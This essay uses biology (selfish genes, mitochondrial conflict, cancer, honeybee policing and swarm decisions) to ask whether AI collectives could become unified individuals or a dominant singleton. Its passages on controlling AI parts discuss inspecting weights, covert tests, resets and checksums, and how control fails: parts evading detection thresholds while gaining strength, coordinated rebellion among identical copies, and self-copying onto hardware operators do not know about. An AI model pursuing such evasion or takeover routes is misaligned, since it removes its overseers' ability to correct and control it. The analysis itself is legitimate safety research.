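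Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short conference abstract with preliminary results. Firms rarely replicate today because training people and transferring an organisation's structure take so many resources, and AI agents could greatly reduce the resources needed for both. If this is right, the first new individuals containing AI might be businesses. There could be thousands of them, each far from dominating the world.

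The remaining combination, a collective that reproduces and also dominates its world, is hard to describe consistently. If the collective produces an independent daughter nearby, it has created a rival and may no longer be supreme. If it keeps full control of the daughter, it seems to have grown a new part, like an aspen sending up another trunk. To reproduce and remain a singleton, it would need its daughters to settle out of reach, and a neighbouring star might be too close.

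Unity and supremacy are therefore logically independent, and selection for unity also conflicts with supremacy. Such selection needs a population of similar wholes, which a singleton can't allow within its reach.

Shulman's argument is compatible with this distinction because it is about causes. He thinks unity would give some groups of copied minds a large advantage over everyone else, and distinct properties can easily occur together if one helps produce the other. But he then needs evidence that the advantage would be big enough, and that one group would win before others became equally unified. Honeybee colonies have been extremely unified for millions of years without any colony coming to rule the rest.

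### Could a lone AI collective be a Darwinian individual?

An AI collective that had eliminated or absorbed all its rivals could still be a Darwinian individual, but only if it could reproduce. The last honeybee colony on Earth, for example, could send out swarms, and the new colonies could differ and compete. Rainey applies this test to combinations of people and AI. Extending it to a collective made up only of AI systems is a further step, but it seems fair because he holds that individuality depends on how heredity works, not on whether the parts are biological.

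A collective could make more of itself in several ways, but not all of them are reproduction. The simplest is to add data centres, which looks like growth. In *Reproduction and Individuality*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) shows that growth and reproduction can be hard to tell apart. When a herd of buffalo grows and then splits in two, for example, it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. He also discusses the ecologist Daniel Janzen's proposal to treat all the dandelions that descend asexually from one seed as a single scattered plant, like a large tree without a trunk.

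By Janzen's reasoning, all copies of one AI model would be a single individual even if rival companies ran them. Godfrey-Smith rejects this reasoning as a general rule because it would imply that bacteria don't reproduce when they divide without mutating, although bacteria obviously evolve. So identical copies can be separate individuals, and sharing the same weights isn't enough to make a thousand AI systems one individual.

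A collective might also replace itself with an improved version every year. This resembles metamorphosis, in which many of an animal's cells die and a very different body takes shape. Godfrey-Smith doesn't count metamorphosis as the kind of reproduction that matters for evolution, because each "parent" can have only one "offspring". If no member of a population ever multiplies, members can differ in fitness only if some disappear without a successor. In a population of one, such a disappearance would end the population. A lone collective that kept retraining itself could therefore change enormously, but not through natural selection among collectives.

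Sending a complete copy of the organisation to a distant place would be reproduction, even though the parent sent only information. A retrovirus reproduces in a similar way, since the infected cell makes all the material of the new virus and the old virus supplies only the pattern. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction. A collective that transmitted its weights and rules of organisation to empty computers would reproduce in much the same way.

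The worst case for the collective would be a version of Millidge's mind cancer in which its parts copied themselves but the collective as a whole never did. It would then contain a Darwinian population without belonging to one. Selection would favour the parts that were best at getting copied, and there would be no competition between collectives to remove those that failed to control this. As an extreme example of such a process in animals, Rainey describes tumour cells in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish that escaped the body in which they arose and now spread from one animal to another as separate evolving lineages.

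### The precedent of Gaia

Biologists have already argued about a unit with no peers and no offspring. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings together regulate the Earth's chemistry, and possibly its climate, somewhat as a body regulates itself. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, recount an objection by Richard Dawkins. Bodies regulate themselves well because bodies that did it badly left fewer descendants. For the Earth to have acquired this ability the same way, there would have to have been many rival Gaias on other planets, most now dead, and the successful ones would have had to spread their life to new planets.

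Meynell and Lopez accept that the Earth isn't a Darwinian individual but argue that it may still be an organism, because organisms are things that persist and needn't belong to a population. A lone AI collective could also qualify if its parts kept one another running. Calling it an organism would then mean that its parts were integrated, but not that selection had made them loyal.

The biologist Ford Doolittle was once among Gaia's critics, but in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* he argues that both of Dawkins's objections were wrong. Selection can work through differences in how long things persist as well as in how much they reproduce. He also thinks there was a population. As Meynell and Lopez explain, all present life descends from one ancestor, and other branches alongside its descendants have died out. Gaia could then be the sole survivor of a competition.

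A lone AI collective might well be a survivor in this sense. Surviving a competition is some evidence of robustness, but selection by survival alone is a much weaker process than the one that shaped bodies. A body's defences built up through a very long series of small improvements, each of which spread because its owners had more offspring. A sole survivor goes through no further rounds of selection. Waring and colleagues also doubt that selection for persistence could make human activity sustainable, because it would reorganise the planet very slowly and selection on rival human groups would probably push in the opposite direction.

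Cooperation within a group often develops because groups compete. Waring and his co-authors mention rival gangs of lobster fishermen, whose fierce competition seems to have made each gang more cooperative internally. A global society can't develop this way, because there is only one planet and so no population of global societies to select among. They call this the population structure problem. An AI collective that had held together against its rivals would face a version of this problem once it defeated the last of them, because it would lose one of the pressures that had kept its parts cooperating.

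A collective that no longer had rivals would not necessarily lose its unity. Good design can come from foresight as well as from selection, and Waring and his co-authors concede that people may solve collective problems more easily than their models predict, since the models leave out foresight. A very intelligent collective would presumably foresee the problem and could build strong internal controls while it still had rivals. But it would have to design and maintain those controls itself, and nothing in the history of life guarantees that they would appear.

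### Does an agency need biological unity?

A serious objection to separating the two properties is that Bostrom's definition calls for a single decision-making *agency*, and perhaps only something like an organism can be an agent. The philosopher Samir Okasha defends a claim of this kind in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists often speak as if living things had goals, saying for example that a cactus grows spines "in order to" keep animals from eating it. Okasha thinks this is justified only when the thing has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness.

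The selfish interests of a group's members can destroy its unity of purpose. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha therefore accepts a group as an agent only if it closely resembles a superorganism. If the same rule held for singletons, a world republic of quarrelling citizens would not be an agency, and every singleton would need something like the unity of a beehive.

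But Okasha's condition is meant only for deciding when biologists may explain evolved traits by treating something as an agent. A republic's policies come from elections and laws, so it doesn't matter whether they evolved to increase the republic's fitness. Bostrom also uses "agency" much more broadly, applying it even to his example of converging values.

Wilson doubts that the condition is so strict even in biology. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from producing pollen, which helps those genes spread through the plant's seeds at the expense of its other genes. If any such conflict ruled out agency, few organisms would be agents. Wilson suggests that we could still treat the plant as an agent that tolerates some misbehaviour among its parts. People are also agents, despite their many conflicting motives.

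The objection still has some force after these replies, because a world council too divided to ever decide anything would hardly be a singleton. But the unity a singleton needs is the ability to make and carry out decisions, and a council can have that ability without its members sharing a reproductive fate.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes another property by asking whether people and AI could form a *cognitive* individual, roughly one in which they jointly maintain and revise a shared stock of memories and ideas. Many biological collectives are units of selection without being single minds. A person and an AI system might also become much more mentally integrated without becoming a unit of selection. If the same distinction applies to groups of AI systems, a complete merger of their memories would not settle whether they were a Darwinian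 individual or whether anyone could stop them.

### What matters strategically

People hope or fear that a singleton will form because of what it could do, and their reasons translate into four requirements. The first three come from the powers in Bostrom's definition, and the fourth goes beyond it.

To be a singleton, the collective must have no outside rival. A collective that controls half the world's chips is not a singleton if another controls the rest and can defend them, however well the first collective's parts cooperate. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies most important to its security. If it couldn't, the world would remain multipolar.

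The collective must also be able to stop any part that threatens the whole, including a coalition of its strongest parts and the parts that do the stopping. A collective whose security forces could take over at will would fail this requirement, even if they had never done so. Since a collective that met the requirement might rarely need to use its power, a long period of peace would be consistent with either meeting or failing it.

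The collective must also be able to bind its parts to a common policy, which differs from being able to destroy them. A ruler whose only weapon is a bomb that would flatten a province can deter a rebellion there, but may be unable to collect a small tax, because nobody believes he would use the bomb over it. The Montreal Protocol is nearly the reverse case, since almost every country has agreed to its limits even though no world authority could compel a great power that decided to leave.

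Finally, the collective's goals must survive the replacement of its parts. Even a singleton that prevented every internal challenge could lose its original goals if each new generation of parts had slightly different ones. Suppose operators replace all the models once a year, and each replacement has a 99% chance of leaving the goals intact. The chance that the goals survive a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance is 99.9% each time, it rises to about 90%.

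Biology shows that a function can outlast the things that perform it. Gut bacteria species vary widely from person to person, but Meynell and Lopez report that their functions are remarkably consistent. Doolittle's slogan for this is "It's the song, not the singers". An AI collective might similarly keep its goals in its rules and training methods, so that they don't depend on any one model.

A world government whose values drifted would still be a singleton at every moment, so a singleton does not strictly need lasting goals. Lasting goals still matter because they determine whether the first winner's aims will shape the distant future or only the next few decades.

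None of the four requirements involves reproduction, so a collective could meet all of them without having offspring. A perfect Darwinian individual could also fail the first requirement. Studying how biological wholes restrain and coordinate their parts can still provide evidence about particular powers, but calling a collective an individual doesn't show that it has them.

### One charter, two results

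A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on enforcement. Three blocs, each with its own AI collective, are deciding whether to race to develop a dangerous technology. A bloc that races gains 4 and costs each of the others 3. Its total then depends on what the others do:

| Other blocs racing | Result if this bloc holds back | Result if it races |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
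| One | −3 | 1 |
| Both | −6 | −2 |

Racing is better by 4 in every row, so a bloc that cares only about its own total will race. All three do, and each ends up with 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the 0 each would have had if none had raced.

The blocs therefore sign a charter that sets up a common authority, bans racing and fines violators 5. Inspectors detect a violation 90% of the time. The expected fine for racing is now 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, more than the 4 a bloc would gain, so it does not race. Now suppose a bloc has enough power of its own to withhold half of any fine. Its expected fine falls to 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, and racing leaves it 1.75 ahead.

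More generally, if *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *q* the share of it that the authority can actually collect, the charter deters racing when

*pqF* > 4.

With these figures, *q* has to be more than 8/9, so a bloc that can withhold slightly over a ninth of the fine has a reason to race.

If a bloc can always withhold half of any fine, raising the fine to 10 restores the expected payment to 4.5. But a bloc with its own power stations and weapons is more likely to have a limit on what anyone can take from it. If that limit is 2.5, the expected payment stays at 2.25 whether the charter sets the fine at 5 or 5,000. Better inspectors wouldn't solve the problem, because the bloc would lose only 2.5 even if it were certain to be caught.

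The charter could even make things worse for those who obey it. Suppose only one bloc can resist. It races while the others hold back, and each of the others loses 3, compared with 2 if there were no charter. If the authority passed the fines it collected on to them, they would still lose almost 1.9 each. They might decide to leave the charter, if they can, and start racing again.

The two versions of the charter have equally good monitoring and differ only in enforcement. Existing international arrangements tend to lack enforcement. Waring and colleagues observe, for example, that strong fines for pollution are more common within nations than between them.

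The three blocs belong to a singleton if the authority can collect its fines in full and deal as effectively with any other threat to its position. If each bloc can withhold half of what it owes, they form a loose hierarchy, even with the same charter and inspectors. This is true whether each bloc is a single superorganism or a noisy democracy.

Greater unity within the blocs might still reduce how much an authority could collect. A divided bloc contains people or AI systems who would rather pay than risk a confrontation, and the authority can bargain with them. A bloc made up entirely of loyal copies has no such members. The more closely the blocs resembled biological individuals, the harder it might be to unite them under a common authority.

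## How far bodies and insect colonies control their own parts

The parts of a body or a beehive cooperate closely, but genes, mitochondria, body cells and worker bees still sometimes gain at the expense of the whole. Biologists have measured how often this happens, and their figures are the best evidence of how much control a whole can have over its parts long after the transition that formed it.

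### Genes that cheat

An animal has two copies of most of its genes, one from each parent, and passes on one of the two in each sperm or egg. Meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, normally gives both copies an equal chance. This helps to unite the genome, because a gene that can't improve its odds of getting into a sperm or egg can spread only by helping its carriers leave more offspring, which usually benefits their other genes too.

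Some stretches of DNA break the rule by getting themselves passed on to the detriment of the organism's other genes. Biologists call them selfish genetic elements. The best-known example is the *t* haplotype in house mice, a block of linked genes that takes up about a third of one chromosome. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) describes the mechanism. A male with one *t* chromosome and one normal one makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but the *t* block produces a poison that cripples the tails of the normal sperm and an antidote that protects its own. The male therefore passes *t* to around 90% of his offspring, and sometimes to as many as 99%.

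Embryos that inherit *t* from both parents usually die in the womb. When two carriers mate, the mother passes *t* to half of the embryos and the father to about 90%, so roughly 45% should inherit it from both. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports a loss close to that, with litters from two carriers averaging four pups instead of seven.

The deaths eventually stop *t* from spreading further. If mice mate at random and male carriers pass *t* to a share τ of their offspring, the share of mice that carry it should settle at

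1 − √((1 − τ)/τ).

With τ at 0.9, two-thirds of all mice should be carriers. In the wild only about 10 to 30% are, and nobody is sure why. Other genes could block the poison, but they seem to be rare in wild mice. Manser and colleagues suspect that females keep the *t* haplotype rarer by mating with several males, because a male carrier has fewer working sperm and tends to lose when they compete with another male's. They followed a free-living population in a barn near Zurich for five and a half years. The *t* haplotype became rarer, and a simulation that included multiple mating could account for the decline.

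So mice have some control over this cheat but haven't got rid of it in an estimated 1.5 to 2 million years. According to *Ancient gene drives*, several such elements may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

### The parliament of genes

Most genes don't cheat, which is surprising given how much a gene can gain by it. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that the rest of the genome acts as a "parliament of genes". *Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022) quotes him as saying that the majority "will combine against any member which pursues its selfish advantage". A cheat harms nearly all the other genes in the same body, so any mutation in them that happens to suppress it ends up in healthier offspring and spreads, without the genes deliberating.

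Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this idea mathematically. Their model covers genes that spread by pushing some trait away from what is best for the organism, for example by making it produce too many daughters. Leigh called the genes that gain from such a distortion the cabal and the rest the commonwealth. In the model, a suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's number of offspring by less than the distortion does. In one example, a distortion of strength *k* reduces that number by a fraction *k*/2, and suppressing it reduces the number by 10%. Suppressors therefore spread when the distortion is stronger than 0.2, while weaker distortions can persist indefinitely.

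Scott and West think that real suppressors reduce fitness very little, so only trivial distortions escape suppression. They also found that selection tends to make a distorter stronger, because a stronger one usually gets into more offspring. The distorter eventually crosses the threshold for suppression, and the suppressor then removes it.

New cheats keep arising, though, and each has some time to spread before a suppressor appears. If cheats and suppressors arise equally often per gene, and θ is the cabal's share of the genome, the average distortion over a long period is about

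*k* × θ/(1 − θ).

| Cabal | Share of the genome (θ) | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome of a fruit fly | 0.001 | 0.1% of full strength |
| X chromosomes and mitochondria of a woman | 0.04 | 4% |
| Hypothetical | 0.25 | 33% |
| Hypothetical | 0.5 | 100% |

The commonwealth wins in real genomes largely because cabals are very small. When a cabal contains a large part of the genome, several of its cheats may be active at once, and the formula is then only approximate.

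The *t* haplotype falls outside this model, because it spreads by disabling rival sperm and doesn't need to distort any trait of the mouse. Veller studied cheats of that type and asked which genes are likely to stop them. A gene on another chromosome gains from suppression only by ending up in healthier offspring. A gene close to the cheat's rival on the same chromosome gains more directly, since the cheat would otherwise destroy it too. When cheating is weak, these close neighbours have a stronger individual interest in stopping it, but there are far fewer of them. In a simple version with *n* equal chromosomes that never exchange pieces, suppression usually comes from the distant majority if

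*n* > 1 + 1/(2δ),

where the cheat gets into (1 + δ)/2 of the offspring. For a weak cheat that gets into 52.5% of them, δ is 0.05, so there must be more than 11 chromosomes. Leigh's majority therefore doesn't always do the policing, and often a small group of directly threatened neighbours does it instead.

Suppression can work well in fruit flies. Chang, Handler and colleagues examined 90 strains for resistance to a selfish genetic element that kills rival sperm, and concluded that widespread suppressors were holding it back (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, 2025). But suppression can conceal a conflict without ending it. Scott and West mention crosses between fly species that produce very uneven numbers of sons and daughters, because the offspring inherit an old selfish element without the gene that used to silence it.

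Genomes also keep DNA that is useless to them. Ågren and Clark (2018) report in *Selfish genetic elements* that 30 to 80% of the DNA in many animals and plants consists of transposable elements, sequences that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Cells silence most of these elements but leave them in place. The genome as a whole therefore has a lot of control over what its genes do, but no central gene exercises that control, and any gene can still mutate into a cheat.

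### Mitochondria and the nucleus

Mitochondria have small genomes of their own, and each cell contains many mitochondria. If one copies its DNA faster than the others, it can take over the cell even if it is worse at supplying energy. *The Red Queen in mitochondria* describes a case in yeast, where a shortened form of mitochondrial DNA copies itself more efficiently than the normal form. Cells full of the shortened form grow slowly and can't respire, yet it spread through laboratory populations in which the yeast mated with unrelated partners.

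Nearly all animals and plants inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother. If both parents contributed, a type of mitochondrion that copies itself quickly could spread to new families with every mating. Inheritance from one parent confines it to the female line in which it arose, and if it makes that line sickly, both decline. This has been the leading explanation for over thirty years, although *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* discusses several alternatives. One is that inheritance from one parent makes cells differ more, so that selection can more easily remove those with many harmful mutations.

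The nucleus helps to enforce the rule that mitochondria come from the mother, but not perfectly. In tobacco, a nuclear gene makes an enzyme that breaks down the DNA of mitochondria in pollen. In *High-frequency biparental inheritance of plant mitochondria upon chilling stress*, Gonzalez-Duran, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often offspring still inherit the father's mitochondria. They used mother plants with a broken mitochondrial gene, whose seeds normally germinate late. Seedlings that sprouted on time had probably received healthy mitochondria from the father, and genetic tests confirmed it. The tests also found fathers' mitochondria in seedlings that looked no different from the rest. In total, 0.18% of the offspring, or about one in 550, had inherited the father's mitochondria. When the researchers disabled the enzyme and let the pollen develop in the cold, the figure rose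 to 7.34%, or about one in 14. The father's mitochondria helped these offspring, and several could make pollen again, which their mothers couldn't.

One-parent inheritance also creates a conflict of its own. Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen, but mitochondria travel only in the seeds. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100. A mitochondrial mutation stops it from making pollen, and the energy saved goes into ten extra seeds:

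| | Normal plant | Plant without pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds produced | 100 | 110 |
| Seeds fathered | 100 | 0 |
| Offspring with its mitochondria | 100 | 110 |
| Copies of a typical nuclear gene passed on | 100 | 55 |

Each nuclear gene has a one in two chance of being passed to any given offspring, which gives the last row. The mutation raises the mitochondria's success by 10% and cuts the nuclear genes' success by 45%. This is cytoplasmic male sterility, the conflict Wilson cited as an objection to a strict definition of agency.

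Nuclear genes often counteract the mitochondrial mutation. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* explains that selection favours nuclear "restorer" genes, which silence the mutation so that the plant makes pollen again. Sometimes both the mutation and its restorer spread to every plant in a population, which hides the conflict until someone crosses the plants with a population that lacks the restorer. If the restorer reduces a plant's fitness, it may never spread to every plant. *Silene, a versatile model system* lists such a fitness reduction as one condition for female plants to persist alongside normal ones.

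Species with both kinds of plant are rare, at less than 1% of flowering plants (*How Do Females Persist?*). Within these species, however, females make up about a quarter of the population on average, and in some the proportion ranges from none to all (*Do Genetic Drift and Gene Flow Affect the Geographic Distribution*). The plant cell is still as complete a merger as evolution has produced, and for more than a billion years neither partner has been able to live alone.

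The nucleus is the nearest thing to a centre in these first two cases. It contains most of the genes and can destroy or silence what the mitochondria contribute. But its power comes from many separate genes that spread independently, and the mitochondria still have a little DNA that is inherited separately from the nuclear genes, which is enough for the conflict to start again.

### Cancer

A body's main protection against cells that multiply at its expense is the single-cell bottleneck: the body grows from one cell, so all its cells start with the same genes. The bottleneck also keeps mutations in the rest of a parent's body from reaching the next generation. A mutation that makes a liver cell divide too fast can kill a person, but the person's children don't inherit it.

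This protection works between generations but does little within a lifetime, when cells keep mutating and competing. Boomsma and Gawne regard a single-cell stage as necessary for complex bodies to evolve but not sufficient. Large bodies also have defences that act during life. A cell with badly damaged DNA normally stops dividing or destroys itself, and the protein p53 is central to this. Most body cells can divide only a limited number of times. Neighbouring cells send signals that restrain growth, and immune cells kill some of the cells that look abnormal.

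Several safeguards together can be much more effective than one. Suppose a cell becomes dangerous only after losing three of them, and its lifetime chance of losing any particular one is 1 in 100,000. If the losses are independent, a body with 10¹³ cells should produce

10¹³ × (10⁻⁵)³ = 0.01

dangerous cells, or one for every hundred people. But a cell that has lost its first safeguard may start to multiply. About 10⁸ cells would lose that one, and if each left a thousand descendants, there would be 10¹¹ cells with only two safeguards left. The expected number of dangerous cells would then be

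10¹¹ × (10⁻⁵)² = 10,

a thousand times as many as before. The numbers are invented, but this is how natural selection among cells gradually defeats defences that look almost perfect on paper.

Real bodies control cancer much better than the second calculation predicts, but far from perfectly. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that about one person in five develops cancer at some point, and that it kills about one man in nine and one woman in twelve. Most cases occur late in life. Bodies have evolved to keep cancer rare only through the years when people have and raise children, because selection does little to improve a defence that fails later.

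An elephant has far more cells than a person and lives for decades, yet elephants don't seem to get cancer more often than people. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of the p53 gene, many of them incomplete, while people have only one. So a larger whole can restrain its parts at least as well as a smaller one if it has evolved stronger safeguards.

None of this control comes from the brain. A damaged cell usually destroys itself, and if it doesn't, its neighbours or the immune system may deal with it. The immune system is the body's closest equivalent to a police force, but its own cells can also escape control, as they do in lymphomas. A body cell keeps nearly everything it needs for independence, including a full set of genes and, when the safeguards fail, the ability to divide without limit.

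### Bees that lay eggs

When a worker honeybee lays eggs, other workers may destroy them. Ratnieks and Visscher tested this policing in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989). In such tests, researchers put worker-laid and queen-laid male eggs into a colony that has a queen, then count how many of each survive. Workers in the 1989 study discriminated strongly against the worker-laid eggs. In experiments of this kind, they typically destroy about 98% of them.

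Policing workers also destroy some of the queen's own eggs. Early experiments suggested that they destroyed about half, but the researchers had moved the eggs with forceps. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that workers removed only 9.6% of undisturbed queen-laid eggs from the cells for males over two days, and 4.1% from the cells for workers. The queen soon laid new eggs in most of the emptied cells.

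Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, then asked how often workers try to lay in an ordinary colony. He chose colonies in which an enzyme from a freshly laid egg could show that the queen wasn't its mother. When he collected eggs every two hours, workers had laid nearly 3% of the male eggs. In overnight collections the figure was only 0.3%, because other workers had had more time to remove the worker-laid eggs. Half of any batch of these eggs disappeared in about 27 minutes. From this rate, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of all male eggs, though anything from 4 to 14% would fit his data, while only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

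Visscher concludes that cooperation in the hive depends on continuing conflict. But very few workers lay eggs. He dissected 3,176 workers from other colonies and found none with a full-sized egg.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, investigated why so few workers try. They compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. For each, they worked out how effective policing was, how closely related the workers were, and what share of workers had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the pattern:

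| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen | Who polices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% | Workers |
| Common wasp (*Vespula vulgaris*) | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% | Workers |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% | Workers |
| *Dolichovespula media* | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% | Queen |
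| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% | Both |

Across all ten species, the more effective the policing, the fewer workers tried to reproduce, with a correlation of −0.94. In colonies with a queen, the most closely related workers reproduced most, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone held them back. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, more closely related workers reproduced less. Kinship therefore does seem to make workers more willing to cooperate, but policing has the larger effect where it exists.

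Ten species are a small sample, and losing a queen changes more about a colony than its policing, but the difference in honeybees is large. In a colony of 35,000, about 25 workers have active ovaries while the queen is alive. If she dies and the workers fail to replace her, the same rates imply that nearly 13,000 would. A model in *When Resistance Is Useless* attributes the difference to deterrence, because a worker does better by not laying eggs at all when other workers will almost certainly destroy them.

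The reason workers police each other is less certain. If only kinship mattered, a worker should prefer the queen's sons to other workers' sons only when relatedness among workers is below 1/2. That fits the honeybee but not the hornet, whose workers police very effectively at a relatedness of 0.68. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* discusses another explanation, that workers who reproduce make the colony less efficient, so the rest of the colony gains by stopping them.

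Honeybee workers, rather than the queen, police worker reproduction, although the colony's order collapses without her. Because the workers do the policing and still have functional ovaries, their restraint can disappear quickly. In *Dolichovespula media*, the queen does the policing and is almost as effective, so either workers or a queen can police an insect colony.

### Individuals that can't stop every threat

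Humans and honeybee colonies are among the clearest biological individuals, yet neither can prevent all cheating by its parts. That alone doesn't mean they would fail Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which concerns threats to the top agency's existence and supremacy. A world government would still be a singleton if some of its citizens evaded tax, and a worker bee raising one son is a comparably minor violation.

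Cancer is different because it kills the whole, and a cheating gene sometimes does too. Ågren and Clark recount that in 1928 the first scientist to describe an X chromosome that cheats its way into more offspring realised that it might drive a population extinct by leaving it with too few males. If a singleton must be able to stop every internal threat to its existence, a human body does not qualify, yet it is still an individual. An AI collective could therefore complete the transition to a single individual as thoroughly as our cells did and still contain parts able to destroy it.

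The comparison also makes the collective look better than it should, because bodies that failed could be replaced. Defences against cancer improved over many generations as badly defended animals died and better defended ones replaced them. A human body also has to hold together for only a few decades before its children start again from single cells. A singleton would have no replacement, and people interested in its long-term effects usually imagine it lasting for thousands or millions of years. Some bristlecone pines have lived for nearly 5,000 years, and some clonal plants for longer, but no known body has lasted a million years.

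Biological control also relies on cheats being unable to plan. In Scott and West's model, selection strengthens a distorter until it triggers its own suppression. A part with foresight could stay just below the level that triggers suppression, take a little at a time and wait until it was too strong to suppress. Genes in a cabal also can't coordinate when to rebel, but AI systems might be able to.

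### Parts that someone can inspect, reset and copy

The people or AI systems running a collective would have tools that no body has. An immune cell identifies another cell by the molecules on its surface, and a worker bee probably judges an egg by its smell. An operator could read all of an AI system's weights, test it on tasks it can't distinguish from real work, and restore it to a saved state every few hours, as Shulman proposed for emulations.

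These tools could prevent some of the problems that bodies have. Cancer begins with copying errors, which computers can detect almost perfectly. An operator can compute a short code, called a checksum, from the original file and from each copy, then delete any copy whose code differs. If even one number in a copy has changed, its code will almost certainly differ. Frequent resets would also interrupt any buildup of successive advantages like the one that occurs in rogue cells. In the earlier calculation, stopping cells from multiplying after their first fault made dangerous cells a thousand times rarer. Parts without a separate route into the next generation would also lack the advantage that mitochondria exploit.

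But a checksum only shows that a copy matches the original. If the original has a hidden fault, each reset restores it. Similarly, someone born with one damaged copy of the p53 gene has it in every cell and will probably develop cancer, often when young.

A shared fault is especially dangerous for a collective whose parts police each other. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have a 1% chance of turning against the collective in some unusual situation. If their faults are independent, about ten will rebel and the other 990 will be available to stop them. If all 1,000 are copies with the same weights and respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none rebels and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number of rebels is ten in both cases, but in the second there may be no systems left to resist them. Scott and West's formula similarly implies that a cabal with 4% of the genome has little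 effect, whereas one with half of it can prevail most of the time. Using several different kinds of AI system would reduce this risk but would bring back some of the conflicting interests that copying was meant to remove.

Resets also erase what an AI system has learned. A system that works on a problem for months needs that knowledge, but its goals may change as it learns. The operator can erase both the knowledge and the change in goals or keep both, but may have no reliable way to undo only the change in goals. Reading the weights doesn't solve this as long as nobody fully understands what they mean.

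All these tools also require access to the system. An operator can't reset a system that runs on someone else's computers, or one that has copied itself to hardware the operator doesn't know about. In a federation of rival blocs, each might keep perfect order among its own copies and still refuse to let outsiders inspect them.

No gene can rewrite the rest of its genome, and no worker bee can replace the whole hive. But where the tools do work, a part of an AI collective that held the master copy and had the authority to order resets could replace every other part, and the others might have no way to replace it. Such a collective could suppress ordinary cheating far better than a body does, but its worst internal threat would then be the part that controlled the resets.

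## Whether a single decision-maker needs a centre

An AI collective could avoid depending on whichever part controls the resets by giving no part that much control. It would then have no ruler, but Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a single decision-making agency. A group can make a decision with nobody in charge, as honeybees do. Philosophers have worked out what else a group needs to count as an agent.

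### How a swarm chooses a home

A honeybee colony divides when it is strong enough. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and the swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while it looks for a new home, usually in a hollow tree. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (American Scientist, 2006), by the biologist Thomas Seeley and two colleagues, describes how the swarm chooses.

Several hundred of the bees act as scouts and search separately for cavities. A scout that finds a suitable one flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back and starts again. The angle of the run indicates the site's direction, and the length of the run indicates its distance. She is likely to repeat this circuit 100 times or more after her first visit to an excellent site, but only about a dozen times after her first visit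 to a mediocre one.

Other scouts follow the dance to the site but inspect it themselves before dancing for it, so one scout's misjudgement doesn't spread far. A scout also dances about 15 fewer circuits each time she comes back, until she stops. A scout who starts with 90 circuits will perform 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one who starts with 30 will perform only 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference in their first dances becomes a sevenfold difference in total. The newcomers to the better site then recruit others.

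Scouts also interfere with one another. A scout committed to one site may butt a bee dancing for another site and give her a brief vibration, called a stop signal. A single stop signal is unlikely to end a dance, but *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* explains that the effects of multiple signals add up.

The swarm settles on a site once 10 to 20 scouts are there at the same time, a number biologists call a quorum. Scouts spend most of their time at the swarm, so 15 at a site means about 150 are visiting it. Nobody knows exactly how scouts sense the quorum. Once they sense it, they return to the swarm and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The whole swarm takes off an hour or more later.

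No bee oversees any of this. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, most bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one. The swarm can choose the best of a dozen sites even though hardly any bee has compared two.

### Experiments on a treeless island

Seeley and his colleagues tested this account on Appledore Island, off Maine. The island has almost no trees, so the swarms they took there had to use the nest boxes they provided. To test first whether a swarm waits until all its dancers agree, they offered several swarms, one at a time, two equally good boxes, each 250 metres away but in different directions. The swarms routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both boxes, so agreement can't be the trigger. But they consistently began preparing to fly once 15 or more scouts were together at one box.

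If a quorum triggers departure, spreading the scouts out should delay it. The researchers put five good boxes close together, so the visiting scouts split up among them. Four swarms took 442 minutes on average to take off, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box.

Swarms also choose well. When the researchers set out four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, nearly all the swarms chose the large one, although scouts never found it first.

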